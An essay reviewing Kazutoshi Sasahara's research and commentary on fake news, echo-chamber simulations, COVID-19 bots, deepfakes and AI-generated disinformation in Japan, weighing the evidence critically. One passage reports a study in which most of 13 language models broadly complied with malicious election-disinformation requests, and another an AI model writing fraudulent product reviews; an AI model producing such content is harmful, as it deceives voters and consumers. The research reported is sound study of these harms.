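# Kazutoshi Sasahara on generative AI and Japan's information environment

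## Sasahara's account of fake news before ChatGPT

Kazutoshi Sasahara (笹原和俊) is a Japanese computational social scientist and a professor at the Institute of Science Tokyo. Computational social science uses large digital records, computer simulations and online experiments to study human behaviour and society, and much of his work concerns how falsehoods spread on social media. He began this work in 2016, six years before OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT. He has since become a frequent commentator on generative AI, systems that produce text, images, sound or video on request. His entry in researchmap, a Japanese directory of researchers, has 54 items under media coverage.

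Before working on fake news, Sasahara studied physics at Chuo University and Tokyo Metropolitan University, and took a doctorate in 2005 at the University of Tokyo's Department of General Systems Studies. Sasahara's entry in the Institute of Science Tokyo's staff database lists complex systems science as a research interest. In a complex system, the behaviour of the whole arises from interactions among its many parts. Sasahara approaches fake news this way, focusing more on what happens when a network connects millions of slightly biased people than on why one person believes a lie.

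Sasahara joined Nagoya University in 2012 and spent the year from April 2016 at Indiana University, with the computer scientist Filippo Menczer as mentor. In *Lecturer Kazutoshi Sasahara*, an interview published by Nagoya University, Sasahara says the timing of the stay led to the choice of topic. Donald Trump won the US presidency that year amid widespread fake news, and Sasahara wondered whether science could explain how a society fragments. Sasahara published a book for general readers, *フェイクニュースを科学する* (roughly, "The Science of Fake News"), in 2018 and a revised edition in 2021. In 2020 Sasahara moved to the Tokyo Institute of Technology, now part of the Institute of Science Tokyo. Sasahara also recalls in the interview that a television special on fake news led to the realisation "that I was not suited for TV", though Sasahara's researchmap list includes a Nippon TV programme from January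 2026.

Misinformation is false or misleading information, whether or not anyone means to deceive. Disinformation is false information that someone makes or spreads to deceive. "Fake news" is a looser term. Sasahara's February 2020 slides for a study group at the PHP think tank, *フェイクニュース拡散の仕組み* ("How fake news spreads"), start with a dictionary definition of fake news as false and often sensational information in the guise of news reporting. Sasahara adds two working definitions for research: fake news is either whatever fact-checkers have judged false or whatever links to a site known for fakes. A computer can apply the link-based definition to millions of posts, but that definition also counts a true article on such a site as fake.

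### Biased people, amplifying systems, advertising money

The PHP slides present fake news as a problem of the "information ecosystem", which consists of producers, intermediaries and consumers. Its weaknesses come from how individuals think and behave. Confirmation bias leads people to collect information that fits their views and ignore the rest, and the availability heuristic makes a claim feel true because they have seen it often. People also copy others, especially people like themselves, and pick up others' emotions.

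These individual weaknesses do not depend on the internet, but Sasahara claims that social media magnify them across the whole system through echo chambers and filter bubbles. An echo chamber is a group of like-minded, mutually connected users in which similar information keeps circulating. A filter bubble is the narrowed view a user gets when algorithms select content to match past preferences. Sasahara (2022), in *SNSの中で“つくられる真実”と“対立する正しさ”*, an article for a Japanese psychology magazine, attributes echo chambers to whom users connect with and filter bubbles to what the filter has learned about them. A shortage of attention underlies both. The amount of information grows exponentially while the human capacity to process it stays the same, so people rely on friends and filters to choose for them.

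The algorithmic part of this account has less evidence behind it. In the 2022 article, Sasahara describes a test of how much a filter could learn from Japanese tweets alone. About 600 people let the researchers collect their tweets and answered twelve either-or questions about themselves, such as whether they drank alcohol or preferred dogs to cats. A machine-learning model then guessed their answers, and was right at least 60% of the time on seven of the twelve questions. It predicted sex and age group well, but 60% is not far above a coin toss, and the test measured what an algorithm can infer about users, not whether any algorithm had narrowed what they saw. The PHP slides even include a 2015 study of Facebook by Bakshy and colleagues which, in Sasahara's summary, found that users' friends, rather than the company's algorithm, filtered out politically diverse news.

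Sasahara (2023), in *エコーチェンバーとフィルターバブル* ("Echo chambers and filter bubbles"), slides for a communications ministry study group, treats both phenomena as parts of one feedback loop in which what people engage with shapes what platforms show them, which shapes what they think. Sasahara also acknowledges that researchers lack good measurements of the harm, that definitions differ from study to study, and that the effects may be small.

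Sasahara's 2022 article classes a false report from the 2016 US election, that the Pope had endorsed Trump, as clickbait for advertising income. Sasahara discusses the economic side most fully in a later comment on a symposium at Keio University, *偽情報の問題の多様な観点* ("Diverse perspectives on the problem of disinformation"; Sasahara, 2024), which calls disinformation both a social and an economic phenomenon. It is social because it arises from the interaction of human cognition with the information environment, and economic because it rests on the platforms' business. Each new user makes a platform more useful to the others, so users and posts multiply. Platforms earn revenue from that growth through the attention economy, a market in which people's limited attention is turned into money, mostly through advertising, and they keep users from leaving with designs that encourage dependence.

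Sasahara concludes that lawmakers have to consider both the social and economic sides of the problem. The reasoning is sound but incomplete. Someone who publishes a falsehood for clicks earns the same whether or not readers believe it, so correcting their beliefs doesn't remove the motive. But Sasahara doesn't estimate how much disinformation is funded by advertising, and the studies below all concern the social side.

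### A model of the echo chamber

In the best known of them, *Social Influence and Unfollowing Accelerate the Emergence of Echo Chambers* (2019), Sasahara, Chen and colleagues used a simulation to ask how little it takes to split a social network. A journal published the final version in 2021, with Menczer among the authors. In a 2017 forerunner, Sasahara, Ciampaglia and colleagues had identified unfollowing as a major driving force.

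Each simulated user holds an opinion, a number *o* between −1 and 1, which one can read as running from liberal to conservative. Users follow one another, and each sees a feed of the latest messages that the accounts they follow have posted or reposted. A message is also just a number, *m*, the opinion it expresses. Every user has a tolerance, ε, and a message counts only if it lies closer than that to the user's own opinion, that is, if |*o* − *m*| < ε. The user then moves towards the messages that count:

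new *o* = old *o* + μ × (average of *m* − old *o*, over the messages within tolerance)

μ is the strength of social influence. At 0, nobody changes their mind, and at 1, a user immediately adopts the average opinion of the messages they agree with.

For example, a user with opinion 0.2, tolerance 0.4 and influence 0.5 might have a feed with messages at 0.5, 0.4 and −0.6. The user ignores the message at −0.6 because it is 0.8 away, which exceeds the tolerance. The other two are 0.3 and 0.2 away, an average of 0.25, and the user moves half that distance, to 0.325. If the distant message had counted too, the average of all three messages would have been 0.1, and the user would have moved in the opposite direction, to 0.15. The move also changes which messages can influence the user next, since a message at −0.1 was within tolerance before the update but is outside it afterwards.

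Next, with probability *q*, the user unfollows an account that posted a disagreeable message, perhaps the one at −0.6, and follows another. The replacement may be a random stranger, a user whose post appeared in the feed, or a friend the platform recommends. Finally, the user either reposts an agreeable message from the feed or posts their own opinion, and the cycle repeats.

In the run that Sasahara describes in the 2022 article, users began with varied opinions and mixed connections. Over a few thousand steps, their feeds became less varied, their opinions polarized, and the network split into two groups. Stronger influence and more frequent unfollowing both sped this up, but even minimal amounts of each were enough to produce segregated communities. Unfollowing matters because a user who only ignores a disagreeable account still has it in the feed and may later find its opinions tolerable,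 which can't happen once the user has cut the tie. Whom people follow also adds to the effect. In *フェイクニュース拡散の仕組み*, an earlier set of slides for the communications ministry, Sasahara (2019) points out that people form closed triangles when they follow friends of their friends, so messages return to those who have already heard them.

Sasahara, Chen and colleagues compared the model with retweets from the 2010 US midterm elections, in which left and right had formed separate clusters, and found the two consistent. This is encouraging but not strong evidence for the mechanism, because retweets show only who passed on whose messages, and the network would look much the same if its members were already divided when they joined. The model's messages also differ only in position, not in truth, so Sasahara's claim that echo chambers are a breeding ground for fake news is a further argument that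 needs evidence from real falsehoods.

### Bots and believers in the pandemic

In June 2020 Sasahara wrote *新型コロナの偽情報はなぜ拡散するのか* ("Why does false information about the new coronavirus spread?") for 情報玉手箱, a Nagoya University web magazine. The article discusses a rumour that Bill Gates planned to implant microchips in people under cover of vaccination. An older theory, that vaccines cause autism, had circulated on Twitter mostly inside one community. The Gates rumour reached several, and a handful of accounts drew an enormous share of the retweets. This is a little hard to reconcile with the echo chamber account, since a completely closed community would have contained the rumour. Influential accounts seem to have spread it between communities.

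*Characterizing the roles of bots during the COVID-19 infodemic on Twitter* (Xu and Sasahara, 2020; journal publication 2021) examined bots, which are accounts run by software. Wentao Xu and Sasahara collected nearly 280 million English tweets about the virus from February to May 2020 and selected those on four topics: the World Health Organization, Trump, Gates, and the theory that 5G phone networks had something to do with the disease. They called a user "non-credible" on a topic if the user shared links from a list of 893 unreliable sites and none from a list of 32 reliable ones, and "credible" in the reverse case. To identify bots, they used Botometer, which rates how likely an account is to be automated from 0 to 1, with a threshold of 0.54.

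On every topic, the retweets formed two dense clusters with few links between them. Bots were active in both, and credible bots were more common than non-credible ones. In the Trump network, credible bots made up 23.5% of labelled users and non-credible bots 3.2%. The non-credible bots focused on popular right-leaning accounts and repeated their posts, behaviour that Xu and Sasahara call parasitic. On the Gates topic, these bots' daily activity correlated strongly with that of non-credible humans (0.91) but hardly at all with that of credible humans (0.04). On the Trump topic, the two correlations were much closer, at 0.96 and 0.82.

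On average, however, human accounts had greater reach than bots on all four topics, as measured by the number of different users who retweeted them. A few non-credible bots drew as many retweets as human accounts did, which is one reason Xu and Sasahara call the bots' effect "non-negligible". The data support this modest claim, especially since Twitter had suspended some accounts before anyone could score them. It is harder to say whether the bots amplified the falsehoods. A correlation between bot and human activity does not prove that the bots influenced humans, and because Xu and Sasahara used the same list of sites to select non-credible bots and non-credible humans, some overlap in what the two groups shared was bound to appear.

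Xu and Sasahara (2021) studied the QAnon conspiracy theory in *A network-based approach to QAnon user dynamics and topic diversity*, published in a journal in 2022. QAnon began in 2017 with anonymous posts signed "Q", and its followers believe that Trump is fighting a secret cabal of child-abusing elites. From 880 million posts about COVID-19, Xu and Sasahara extracted 308,631 English tweets that mentioned QAnon or the "deep state". The retweets again split users into two clusters, with 40,512 in the pro-QAnon cluster and 5,480 in the anti-QAnon one. By August 2021, about 62% of the pro-QAnon accounts had been suspended or closed, compared with 12% of the anti-QAnon accounts.

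Among the accounts that Botometer could score, bots outnumbered humans on both sides: 8,239 to 6,016 among supporters, and 2,861 to either 2,592 or 1,592 among opponents (the paper gives both figures). The counts also need caution because Xu and Sasahara set the bot threshold at 0.7 and cite their earlier paper as having validated it, but that paper reports 0.54, on an older version of Botometer. The earlier paper's check was also weaker than it looks. Two people sorted 200 accounts by hand, and their broad agreement with each other doesn't show that they agreed with Botometer.

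The number of users who mainly retweeted QAnon supporters peaked in April 2020 and then fell month by month, while the opposing side grew again in July. Xu and Sasahara suggest that Twitter's suspensions might have contributed to the decline, though they had no comparison that could separate the effect of the suspensions from a natural loss of interest. They also mapped which hashtags appeared together to see what other topics were linked to QAnon. The map included US politics, human rights, religion and daily life under lockdown, with clusters in French, Spanish, Italian and Japanese. In his Keio comment, Sasahara cites this as evidence of QAnon's global influence. But of the ten topic groups that Xu and Sasahara compared, the one for "J-Anon", the Japanese offshoot, was the only one in which opponents used the hashtags more than supporters did, by 68% to 32%.

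In all this work, people wrote the falsehoods and software at most repeated them, but Sasahara did not expect that to last. The 2022 article, published in July, four months before ChatGPT, describes a fake video from that March in which Ukraine's president, Volodymyr Zelensky, seemed to call on the country to surrender. The video was a deepfake, a realistic image, recording or video, usually of a person, synthesised with deep learning. It was a poor one, since the body hardly moved and the voice was too low, but Sasahara found the thought of a better version chilling. GPT-3, OpenAI's language model of the time, could already write text that passed for human work, and Sasahara predicted that such tools would sooner or later become commodities, so that anyone could easily make a sophisticated fake article or video. A book on deepfakes followed in 2023.

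## The claim that generative AI makes convincing fakes cheap and plentiful

Sasahara's book on deepfakes, *ディープフェイクの衝撃* (roughly "The Shock of Deepfakes"), came out in February 2023, three months after ChatGPT. In his Keio comment of December 2024, Sasahara cites it for the point that the technology can make anyone appear to say or do things they never said or did. He adds a broader claim there: the rapid evolution of generative AI could make disinformation both more sophisticated and more plentiful, and so aggravate the social problems he had been studying since 2016. Spelled out, the argument runs roughly as follows:

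1. Generative AI makes fakes cheap and easy to produce.
2. People cannot tell these fakes from real content.
3. More falsehood therefore circulates.
4. Social media amplify it, and the harm grows.

In *Redesigning the Information Society*, a 2024 Tokyo Tech interview, Sasahara says that rumours and propaganda have long existed, but that two things are different today. Social media spread information fast and on a large scale, and generative AI makes it easy to create falsehoods that pass for reality. Since social media were already spreading rumours in 2016, the case against AI depends on how much cheaper and more convincing it makes fakes, and on whether that changes what people see and believe.

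### What became cheaper

Fakes have become easier to make, most clearly in the case of images. On 22 May 2023, a picture of black smoke beside an official-looking building spread across social media with the claim that it showed an explosion near the Pentagon. According to a fact check in West Hawaii Today (2023), the posts briefly unsettled the stock market before officials explained that there had been no blast. The Mainichi newspaper covered the case that month in an article that the Institute of Science Tokyo database lists among Sasahara's media appearances. The headline includes an unattributed warning that even an ordinary person can make such a picture in tens of seconds.

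The Pentagon picture is an odd example of a *convincing* fake, though, since experts found signs of AI in it. It is also a single image, so it is little evidence of mass production. It did damage because people shared it quickly and news outlets outside the United States picked it up.

Sasahara considers video more dangerous than text. A Yomiuri report, reprinted by the Borneo Bulletin, covers a fake video of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida that took its maker about an hour. In the report, Sasahara says videos appeal to people more than written materials and so create a negative impression more directly. He also says the amount of confusion a fake video causes depends on its content.

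Fake text was already easy to mass-produce before generative AI. Asia News Network's *AI-generated text undermining societal norms in Japan* (2023), another reprinted Yomiuri article, reports that the US Federal Communications Commission received 22 million public comments in 2017, more than 80% of them apparently fake. One suspect was a 19-year-old student. Language models can word each copy differently, which makes the fakes harder to catch than one paragraph submitted a million times.

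The article also describes a company employee in Saitama who for about five years had written paid reviews of products he had never used, sometimes more than ten a day. When he ran out of ideas, he gave a product description to an AI model, which instantly wrote a positive review of about 200 characters. That spring, the operator of a site that checks online reviews had noticed a sudden rise in reviews written in the style of research papers, and attributed several hundred of them to AI. AI made the fraud this man was already committing less tedious. It probably also lets less patient people do the same, but the article doesn't measure how many do.

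### Whether people can tell

Mitsui (2025), in the Japan News column *Artificial Intelligence Pollutes Web with Fake Info*, quotes Sasahara as saying that it is becoming hard to distinguish fact from falsehood. As evidence, Sasahara cites a Swiss team's experiment, which Giovanni Spitale, Nikola Biller-Andorno and Federico Germani published in *Science Advances* in June 2023 as *AI Model GPT-3 (Dis)informs Us Better than Humans*.

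The team showed 697 people tweets about subjects on which false claims are common, such as vaccines, climate change and 5G. Twitter users had written some of the tweets and GPT-3 the others, and both sets included accurate and false ones. Participants judged whether each tweet was accurate and whether a human or a machine had written it. They did no better than chance at identifying the author, but they recognized 92% of the false human tweets as false, and 89% of the false GPT-3 tweets. They also recognized 84% of the accurate GPT-3 tweets as accurate, compared with 72% of the accurate human tweets.

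The experiment strongly supports the claim that people can't tell *who wrote* a short text, but its support for the claim that they can't tell whether the text is *true* is much weaker. Sasahara's remark to Mitsui concerns truth. The three-point difference still matters at scale, because the share of false tweets that readers mistook for true rose from 8% to 11%, an increase of more than a third. But the tool also made accurate messages clearer, and health ministries can use it as easily as conspiracy theorists can.

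GPT-3 dates from 2020, so the result is best read as a historical baseline. In *Large Language Models Can Consistently Generate High-Quality Content for Election Disinformation Operations*, Angus Williams and colleagues (2025) tested 13 language models. They gave the models 2,200 malicious requests set in British politics, and most models broadly complied. In experiments with 2,340 people, evaluators failed more than half the time to identify text from almost all the models released since 2022 as machine-written. Text from several models seemed more human than text written by people. This removes most doubt that models can pass as human writers, at least for short texts. But the experiments measured how human the text seemed, and again did not test whether anyone believed it.

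*Characterizing AI-Generated Misinformation on Social Media* (Drolsbach, Demirel and Pröllochs, 2025) reviews earlier detection studies and reports that AI-generated pictures, voices and video are typically very hard for both people and software to detect. A March 2024 Nikkei xTech article in Sasahara's media list has a headline to the same effect. Failing to notice that such material is AI-generated comes closer to being deceived than failing to notice that a text is, because a photograph serves as evidence in a way that a sentence doesn't. A reader can doubt a well-written claim about an explosion, but someone who believes a picture of the explosion is a real photograph has already accepted most of the claim.

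### Hoaxes that needed no AI

A lot of false information can circulate without convincing fakes, as it did after the Noto Peninsula earthquake of 1 January 2024. A government research institute examined 16,739 disaster reports posted on X in the first 24 hours and estimated that 10% of the requests for rescue were false, according to the Nippon.com article *False Information Common in X Posts About Noto Peninsula Earthquake*. *令和6年能登半島地震におけるインターネット上の偽・誤情報の流通・拡散の状況*, part of a 2024 white paper by the Ministry of Internal Affairs and Communications, reports 1,091 rescue requests in that sample, about twice as many as after the 2016 Kumamoto earthquake.

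Police arrested one man that July. According to The Japan Times (2024), they suspected him of writing about a dozen posts claiming that his family was trapped under a collapsed house, with an address copied from a smartphone map. Officers went to the address and found no collapsed house and nobody injured. In *Fake posts about Japan earthquake put spotlight on nuisance actors, scammers*, Ryall describes how well-meaning users made things worse by passing such appeals on. Sasahara's media list includes a Yomiuri article from that week whose headline also points to well-meaning third parties. Making a fake of this kind takes only an address and a plausible emergency, and readers share it because someone could die if they ignored a real appeal.

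Shibuya and Nakazato (2024), in a report to a ministry study group, link many of the falsehoods to changes at X that gave users a financial reason to chase views. They found 3,938 suspected copycat posts on X, which fell into 54 near-identical patterns. Users who apparently did not normally write in Japanese produced 91.9% of the copies, though they wrote only 16.8% of posts overall. This fits Sasahara's account of the attention economy well, and it suggests that a payment rule can increase the supply of falsehoods as effectively as a new technology. Two months later, Sankei reported on a similar practice involving AI. Its article, which is on Sasahara's list, covers suggestive videos of apparently AI-generated women, and the headline connects them to views and possibly revenue.

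The Star's *Disinformation spreads on social media after Japan quake* (2025) describes fake news videos, apparently made with AI, that appeared on TikTok after an earthquake on 8 December 2025. They placed the epicentre in the north of Tokyo Bay and reported a record tsunami in Miyagi. TikTok also carried an older kind of fake, real footage of past tsunamis presented as new. No deepfake detector would catch that footage, because it is genuine.

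Not every rumour grows as the tools improve. A July 2026 overview from the communications ministry includes a Jiji news report that the theory of man-made earthquakes circulated again after the April 2026 earthquake off Sanriku, but in fewer posts than before. One rumour is weak evidence about the total volume of rumours, and this one has never depended on realistic images. But it shows that a falsehood can appear in fewer posts even as it becomes easier to produce.

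### Supply and demand

In *Misinformation Reloaded?*, a 2023 article in a Harvard journal, Felix Simon, Sacha Altay and Hugo Mercier dispute that cheap production of fakes leads to greater harm. They argue that the internet already held far more falsehood than anyone could read, and that most people saw little of it because they got their news from mainstream sources. The small minority who consumed a great deal were looking for it. Doubling the supply does little if nobody has more time or desire to consume it, and each new fake still has to compete for attention with everything else online.

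Simon and colleagues make a similar point about quality. People who wanted realistic fakes could already edit photographs, but many didn't bother, because a real picture with a false caption worked well enough. The tsunami footage of 2025 is an example. They also doubt that AI will do much harm by tailoring messages to individual readers, partly because the message still has to reach them. This part of their objection is weaker now, because someone talking to a chatbot is already paying attention to it and telling it about themselves.

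Sasahara's own premises partly support the objection. If attention is the scarce resource, as he argues, extra content should mostly compete with existing content. Cheap production can still matter because it lets a producer make a thousand attempts and profit from the one that spreads. It can also supply fakes in the first hours after a disaster, when people want pictures and few real ones exist. How much this matters depends on how often either happens.

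Drolsbach and colleagues offer the best evidence on this. They used Community Notes, X's system in which users write corrections that become visible once people with differing views rate them helpful. The data cover 82,076 misleading posts from January 2023 to January 2025, about an eighth in Japanese. The researchers used a language model to classify whether each note described the post's content as AI-generated, and found that 6,024 posts, or 7.33%, had such notes.

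For more than nine in ten misleading posts, the note writers mentioned no AI content. The true share of posts with AI content is probably higher than this count, because nobody would label a perfect fake as AI, and machine-written text would be especially easy to miss. Only 12.63% of the posts identified as AI had no image or video, compared with 30.16% of the others. The count is therefore closer to a measure of *recognized* AI fakes, mostly visual ones, and the tools have improved since January 2025.

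The same bias affects the finding on believability. In the study by Drolsbach and colleagues, a language model rated 76.83% of AI posts as low in believability, against 61.50% of other misleading posts, and about 6% of each group as high. The model was told that users had flagged every post as misleading, but human coders who compared pairs of posts largely agreed with it. The result is evidence against the idea that the typical AI fake is unusually convincing, but it doesn't cover fakes that convinced everyone, because nobody would have flagged them.

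However, AI posts spread further. On average, they received 40.19% more views than other misleading posts, so about 7% of the posts drew about 10% of the views. Some of this difference is due to what the posts were about and who posted them, but after adjusting for topic, tone, media type and account features such as followers, Drolsbach and colleagues still found 12.28% more views, 19.25% more likes and 15.91% more reposts. Based on Simon and colleagues' argument, one might not have expected AI fakes to draw more attention than other misleading posts.

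But people who share a post don't necessarily believe it. Entertainment was the topic of 18.73% of AI posts and 9.89% of other misleading posts, and posts with low believability tended to attract more likes and views than more believable ones. Many people were presumably passing on something funny or strange. This fits poorly with Sasahara's emphasis on anger and anxiety. In the Keio comment, he cites a study of about 70 million posts on the Chinese platform Weibo in which anger spread furthest, reaching at least friends of friends of friends, and he warns that disinformation carrying either emotion may spread whether or not it is true. On X, 60.56% of AI posts were negative, compared with 72.25% of other misleading posts. The extra reach of AI posts must come largely from something other than negative emotion, perhaps novelty or visual appeal.

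### Misleading without being false

Sasahara also cites a study that challenges any account centred on fabrication. In *Quantifying the Impact of Misinformation and Vaccine-Skeptical Content on Facebook* (2024), Jennifer Allen, Duncan Watts and David Rand asked which content did most to discourage Americans from getting vaccinated against COVID-19. They ran experiments with more than 18,000 people to measure how reading various items changed their intention to get vaccinated. They then used the results to predict the effect of 13,206 links that had circulated on Facebook in early 2021, and multiplied each predicted effect by the number of people who had seen the link.

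Links that fact-checkers had flagged as false drew 8.7 million views, or 0.3% of the 2.7 billion views of vaccine links. Unflagged content that cast doubt on vaccines had an estimated effect 46 times as large. One newspaper story accurately reported that a healthy doctor had died two weeks after a vaccination, but its headline suggested that the vaccine was the cause, which nobody had established. The story reached nearly 55 million people.

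Sasahara suggests that anxiety about vaccination may lead people to seek out such stories repeatedly, but the calculation doesn't depend on that conjecture. A flagged falsehood did more damage per view than the average sceptical but unflagged story, but far fewer people saw one. The unflagged stories did more damage overall because they were more widely distributed, as Simon and colleagues would predict, and their most influential distributors included respectable newspapers. The study measured intentions rather than vaccinations, and its Facebook data predate ChatGPT. A language model could produce misleading accounts of true events in bulk, but it couldn't give them a newspaper's readership.

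### What the echo chamber model can add

Sasahara's remaining premise is that social media amplify the fakes. The Yomiuri went further in a December 2023 headline, on an article in his media list, claiming that AI-made videos cause echo chambers. That wording came from an editor, not Sasahara. In the model that Sasahara, Chen and colleagues built, networks split without any fakes.

Under the model's rules, even a flood of fakes can move a user only a limited distance in a single update. Every message that counts lies within the tolerance ε of the user's opinion, so their average does too, and the user moves by less than μ × ε however many messages arrive. The earlier user, with opinion 0.2, tolerance 0.4 and influence 0.5, moved to 0.325 after seeing agreeable messages at 0.5 and 0.4. Ten extra messages at 0.5 would take this user only to about 0.346. Ten at 0.7 would have no effect, because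 they lie outside the tolerance.

This looks a lot like a mathematical version of the demand objection, that people ignore messages too far from what they already think, however many they see. The model gives more support to Sasahara's claim over the long run. A flood that continued through many updates could pull the user close to 0.5, and from there a message at 0.7 would be within tolerance. Fakes could also crowd other messages out of a feed that shows only the latest posts. But a flood of sincere opinions would have the same effect, since the model doesn't distinguish true messages from false ones.

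## Elections, trust and the advantage that fakes give to liars

Even if nobody fell for the fakes, generative AI could do harm by giving people a reason to doubt what is real. Sasahara ends his Keio comment of December 2024 with this danger. He writes that if false information is completely indistinguishable from true information, calling it true or false becomes equally meaningless. Lying then becomes advantageous, which he calls the "liar's dividend". Digital media also lose much of their credibility as records, because anyone can synthesise any image, sound or video.

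### Two meanings of the liar's dividend

The term "liar's dividend" comes from the American legal scholars Robert Chesney and Danielle Citron. Schiff, Schiff and Bueno (2024) explain Chesney and Citron's idea in *The Liar's Dividend*. A politician caught on tape claims that the tape is fake, and some people believe the denial because they know that fakes exist. The dividend is whatever the politician gains from the denial, such as authority, reputation or a better chance of re-election. Sasahara's gloss, that it pays to lie, is broader and could cover any falsehood that benefits the person behind it, including the fake itself.

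The narrower form of the liar's dividend requires an audience that has heard of fakes, but the fakes needn't be convincing. In 2017, years before ChatGPT, the American mayor Jim Fouts dismissed recordings of himself insulting women and Black people as "phony, engineered tapes", although experts judged them genuine. That same year, Spain's foreign minister, Alfonso Dastis, claimed that images of police violence in Catalonia were "fake photos". Anyone who warns the public about deepfakes, including Sasahara, may therefore add a little to the dividend.

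Sasahara's first step is more charitably read as saying that "true" and "false" keep their meaning, but someone who has only the recording can't tell which it is. Taken literally, the step goes too far. The Noto rescue hoax was false however real it looked, and police found that out by going to the address. A perfect fake takes away only the ability to judge by looking. The literal reading would also undermine the second step, because a politician gains nothing by calling a video fake unless the audience still cares whether it is.

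How much a recording loses as evidence then depends on how common convincing fakes are. Suppose a voter thinks there is a 10% chance that a politician has taken a bribe, and that if so, there is a 50% chance that a video of it will surface. Suppose also that a convincing fake surfaces for 1% of innocent politicians. If a video appears, Bayes' rule puts the chance of guilt at

(0.10 × 0.50) / (0.10 × 0.50 + 0.90 × 0.01) ≈ 0.85

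If fakes surface for 10% of innocent politicians, the same video raises the estimate only to about 36%. At 50%, the video is worthless as evidence, because innocent politicians are as likely as guilty ones to appear in such a video. This happens only if fakes are common or the voter thinks they are. Flawless fakes are not enough, since those in the 1% case could be flawless too. A voter who overestimates how common fakes are will dismiss good evidence, so a liar can benefit just by encouraging that mistake.

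### Politicians who cry fake

Schiff and colleagues tested whether falsely calling a real scandal fake helps a politician, in five experiments with more than 15,000 American adults. They used four real scandals involving American politicians. Across all five experiments, 11,820 participants read about a scandal, and in two of them another 3,467 watched it on video. The researchers followed the scandal with an invented response in which the politician called the story fake news or a deepfake. Some of these responses played on uncertainty about what to believe, and others blamed political opponents to rally the politician's own side. For comparison, the researchers tested an apology, a simple denial and no response at all.

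Both kinds of false claim increased support for the politician across party lines among people who had read about the scandal, and they worked better than silence or an apology. They mostly failed among people who had seen it on video, although blaming opponents still helped in one experiment.

The false claims were also at least as effective as a simple denial. If the two work about equally well, much of the liar's dividend is just the ordinary benefit of denying an accusation. The effect on belief in the scandal was mixed, so some people may have backed the politician without accepting the excuse. Trust in the media generally did not fall, although the researchers had expected it to. This counts against the idea that each false claim of fakery reduces public trust, but an experiment of this kind can't rule out damage that builds up over years.

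The difference between text and video supports Sasahara's argument, even though the lie failed against video. Anyone has always been able to invent a written report, so text has long been close to the limit he describes, and the lie works against text. Video was much harder to fake at the time of the study, and participants mostly held the politician to what they had seen. If fake video becomes as easy to make as fake text, that protection should weaken. The study came out in February 2024 and video generators have improved greatly since, so its video result is the one most likely to be out of date.

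### A fake prime minister and a real warship

In November 2023, Sasahara commented publicly on a fake video of Prime Minister Fumio Kishida that had been presented as real. His media list also includes a programme the following spring about real footage of a Japanese warship that people suspected was fake.

The Kishida video appeared to show him making vulgar statements on live television, with Nippon TV's logo and a "Breaking News" caption. The Yomiuri Shimbun traced it to a 25-year-old man in Osaka Prefecture. He had trained an AI tool on recordings of Kishida's news conferences and a party speech, used it to turn his own voice into Kishida's, and adjusted the mouth to match. He posted the video on Niconico and other sites in the summer. In November, a 30-second clip on X drew more than 2.3 million views. The man called it satire. Sasahara told the newspaper that a fake made to look like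 news attracts attention and spreads.

He was right that it would attract attention, but the views don't show that anyone was deceived. Some viewers commented that it was a malicious fake or an example of the ill effects of AI. The video didn't give liars an excuse at the time, but it might later. A Japanese politician embarrassed by a genuine recording could dismiss it as fake and cite the Kishida clip as a precedent.

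The warship video appeared on the Chinese site Bilibili on 26 March 2024. It lasted 19 seconds and seemed to come from a drone flying over the Izumo, a helicopter destroyer docked at Yokosuka. researchmap lists a Fuji TV news programme of 1 April among Sasahara's appearances, and the headline in the university database concerns this footage. At the time, it was unclear whether the video was real. The Diplomat's *Japan Investigates Alleged Chinese Drone Footage of JS Izumo* (2024) describes an official investigation into the question, and AFP's *Japan says viral video of naval destroyer likely real, not fabricated* mentions early speculation that AI had generated the footage. When AFP reported on it, the video had about 187,000 views on Bilibili, less than a tenth of the Kishida clip's total on X.

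On 9 May the Defence Ministry said the video was probably real, according to Jiji Press' *Online Video of Japanese Destroyer Likely Real*. In the ministry's transcript of a press conference the next day, *Press Conference by Defense Minister Kihara on Friday, May 10, 2024*, a reporter instead asks how a drone could have filmed the ship when the law restricts such flights, and what the minister will do about drones that radar can't easily detect.

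This case illustrates Sasahara's concern better than the Kishida video does. The possibility of AI left a real security failure in doubt for 44 days. But it isn't quite a liar's dividend, because there is no sign that the ministry lied. It investigated and then confirmed something embarrassing to itself. The recording was still useful as evidence, since investigators could reach a judgement, even if only a probable one, but this took six weeks. That delay may not matter much for a ship in dock, but an election campaign in Japan can be over in less than three weeks.

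### The elections of 2025 and 2026

In March 2024, the Asahi newspaper linked the liar's dividend to elections in an article that the Institute of Science Tokyo database lists under Sasahara's media coverage. In the headline, an editor called the dividend a threat to elections and asked whether anyone can hold liars accountable for it. The upper house election in July 2025 and the lower house election in February 2026 give some idea of how the threat has developed.

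False claims circulated in 2025. The Nation (Thailand)'s *2025 POLLS* (2025) describes a post with a video falsely claiming that Prime Minister Shigeru Ishiba had threatened a newscaster during a commercial break. Parliament had shelved its discussions of the problem that June, leaving parties and platforms to deal with it. Asia News Network's *Certain claims spread rapidly on social media during Japan’s Upper House election* reports that the company Japan Nexus Intelligence found about 9,400 accounts that behaved like bots, for example by reposting many times in a short period. The company looked more closely at 170 that seemed especially likely to be bots. Enthusiastic human supporters also repost a lot, so the 9,400 accounts are best described as suspicious.

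There were also reports that foreign actors had used generative AI and bot farms, and the digital minister, Masaaki Taira, acknowledged the threat. The OECD's monitor of AI incidents has an AI-generated entry on the affair, *AI-Driven Foreign Election Interference Prompts Japanese Government Response*. The entry classes the affair as a hazard rather than an incident because the coverage reported no actual harm.

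AI was more visible in the 2026 campaign. The Decoder's *Japan's lower house election becomes a testing ground for generative AI misinformation* describes a fake video of two party leaders beside a communist-style red logo, and a YouTube channel on which AI-generated grandmothers ranted about politics. The channel drew nearly six million views, but these don't measure deception, because an obviously artificial grandmother can express a real opinion. GMO Brand Security's *Social Media Research Report on the February 2026 General Election* (2026), produced with the AI company NABLAS, draws on 3,518,661 items. These were collected by searching for parties, candidates and similar keywords, so the total is not a count of fakes. GMO Brand Security and NABLAS point out in their Japanese white paper that using generative AI does not make something disinformation.

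The best evidence on whether voters believed false information comes from an online survey that Morihiro Ogasawara of Toyo University ran from election night to 10 February. Jiji Press' *False Info Perceived as True by Many Voters in Japan Election* (2026) reports that 921 of 1,793 respondents had seen at least one of five confirmed falsehoods, and that about 80% of those who had encountered false information believed it, or roughly two in five of all respondents. Ogasawara thought the volume of false information had outpaced television and other news media during the short campaign.

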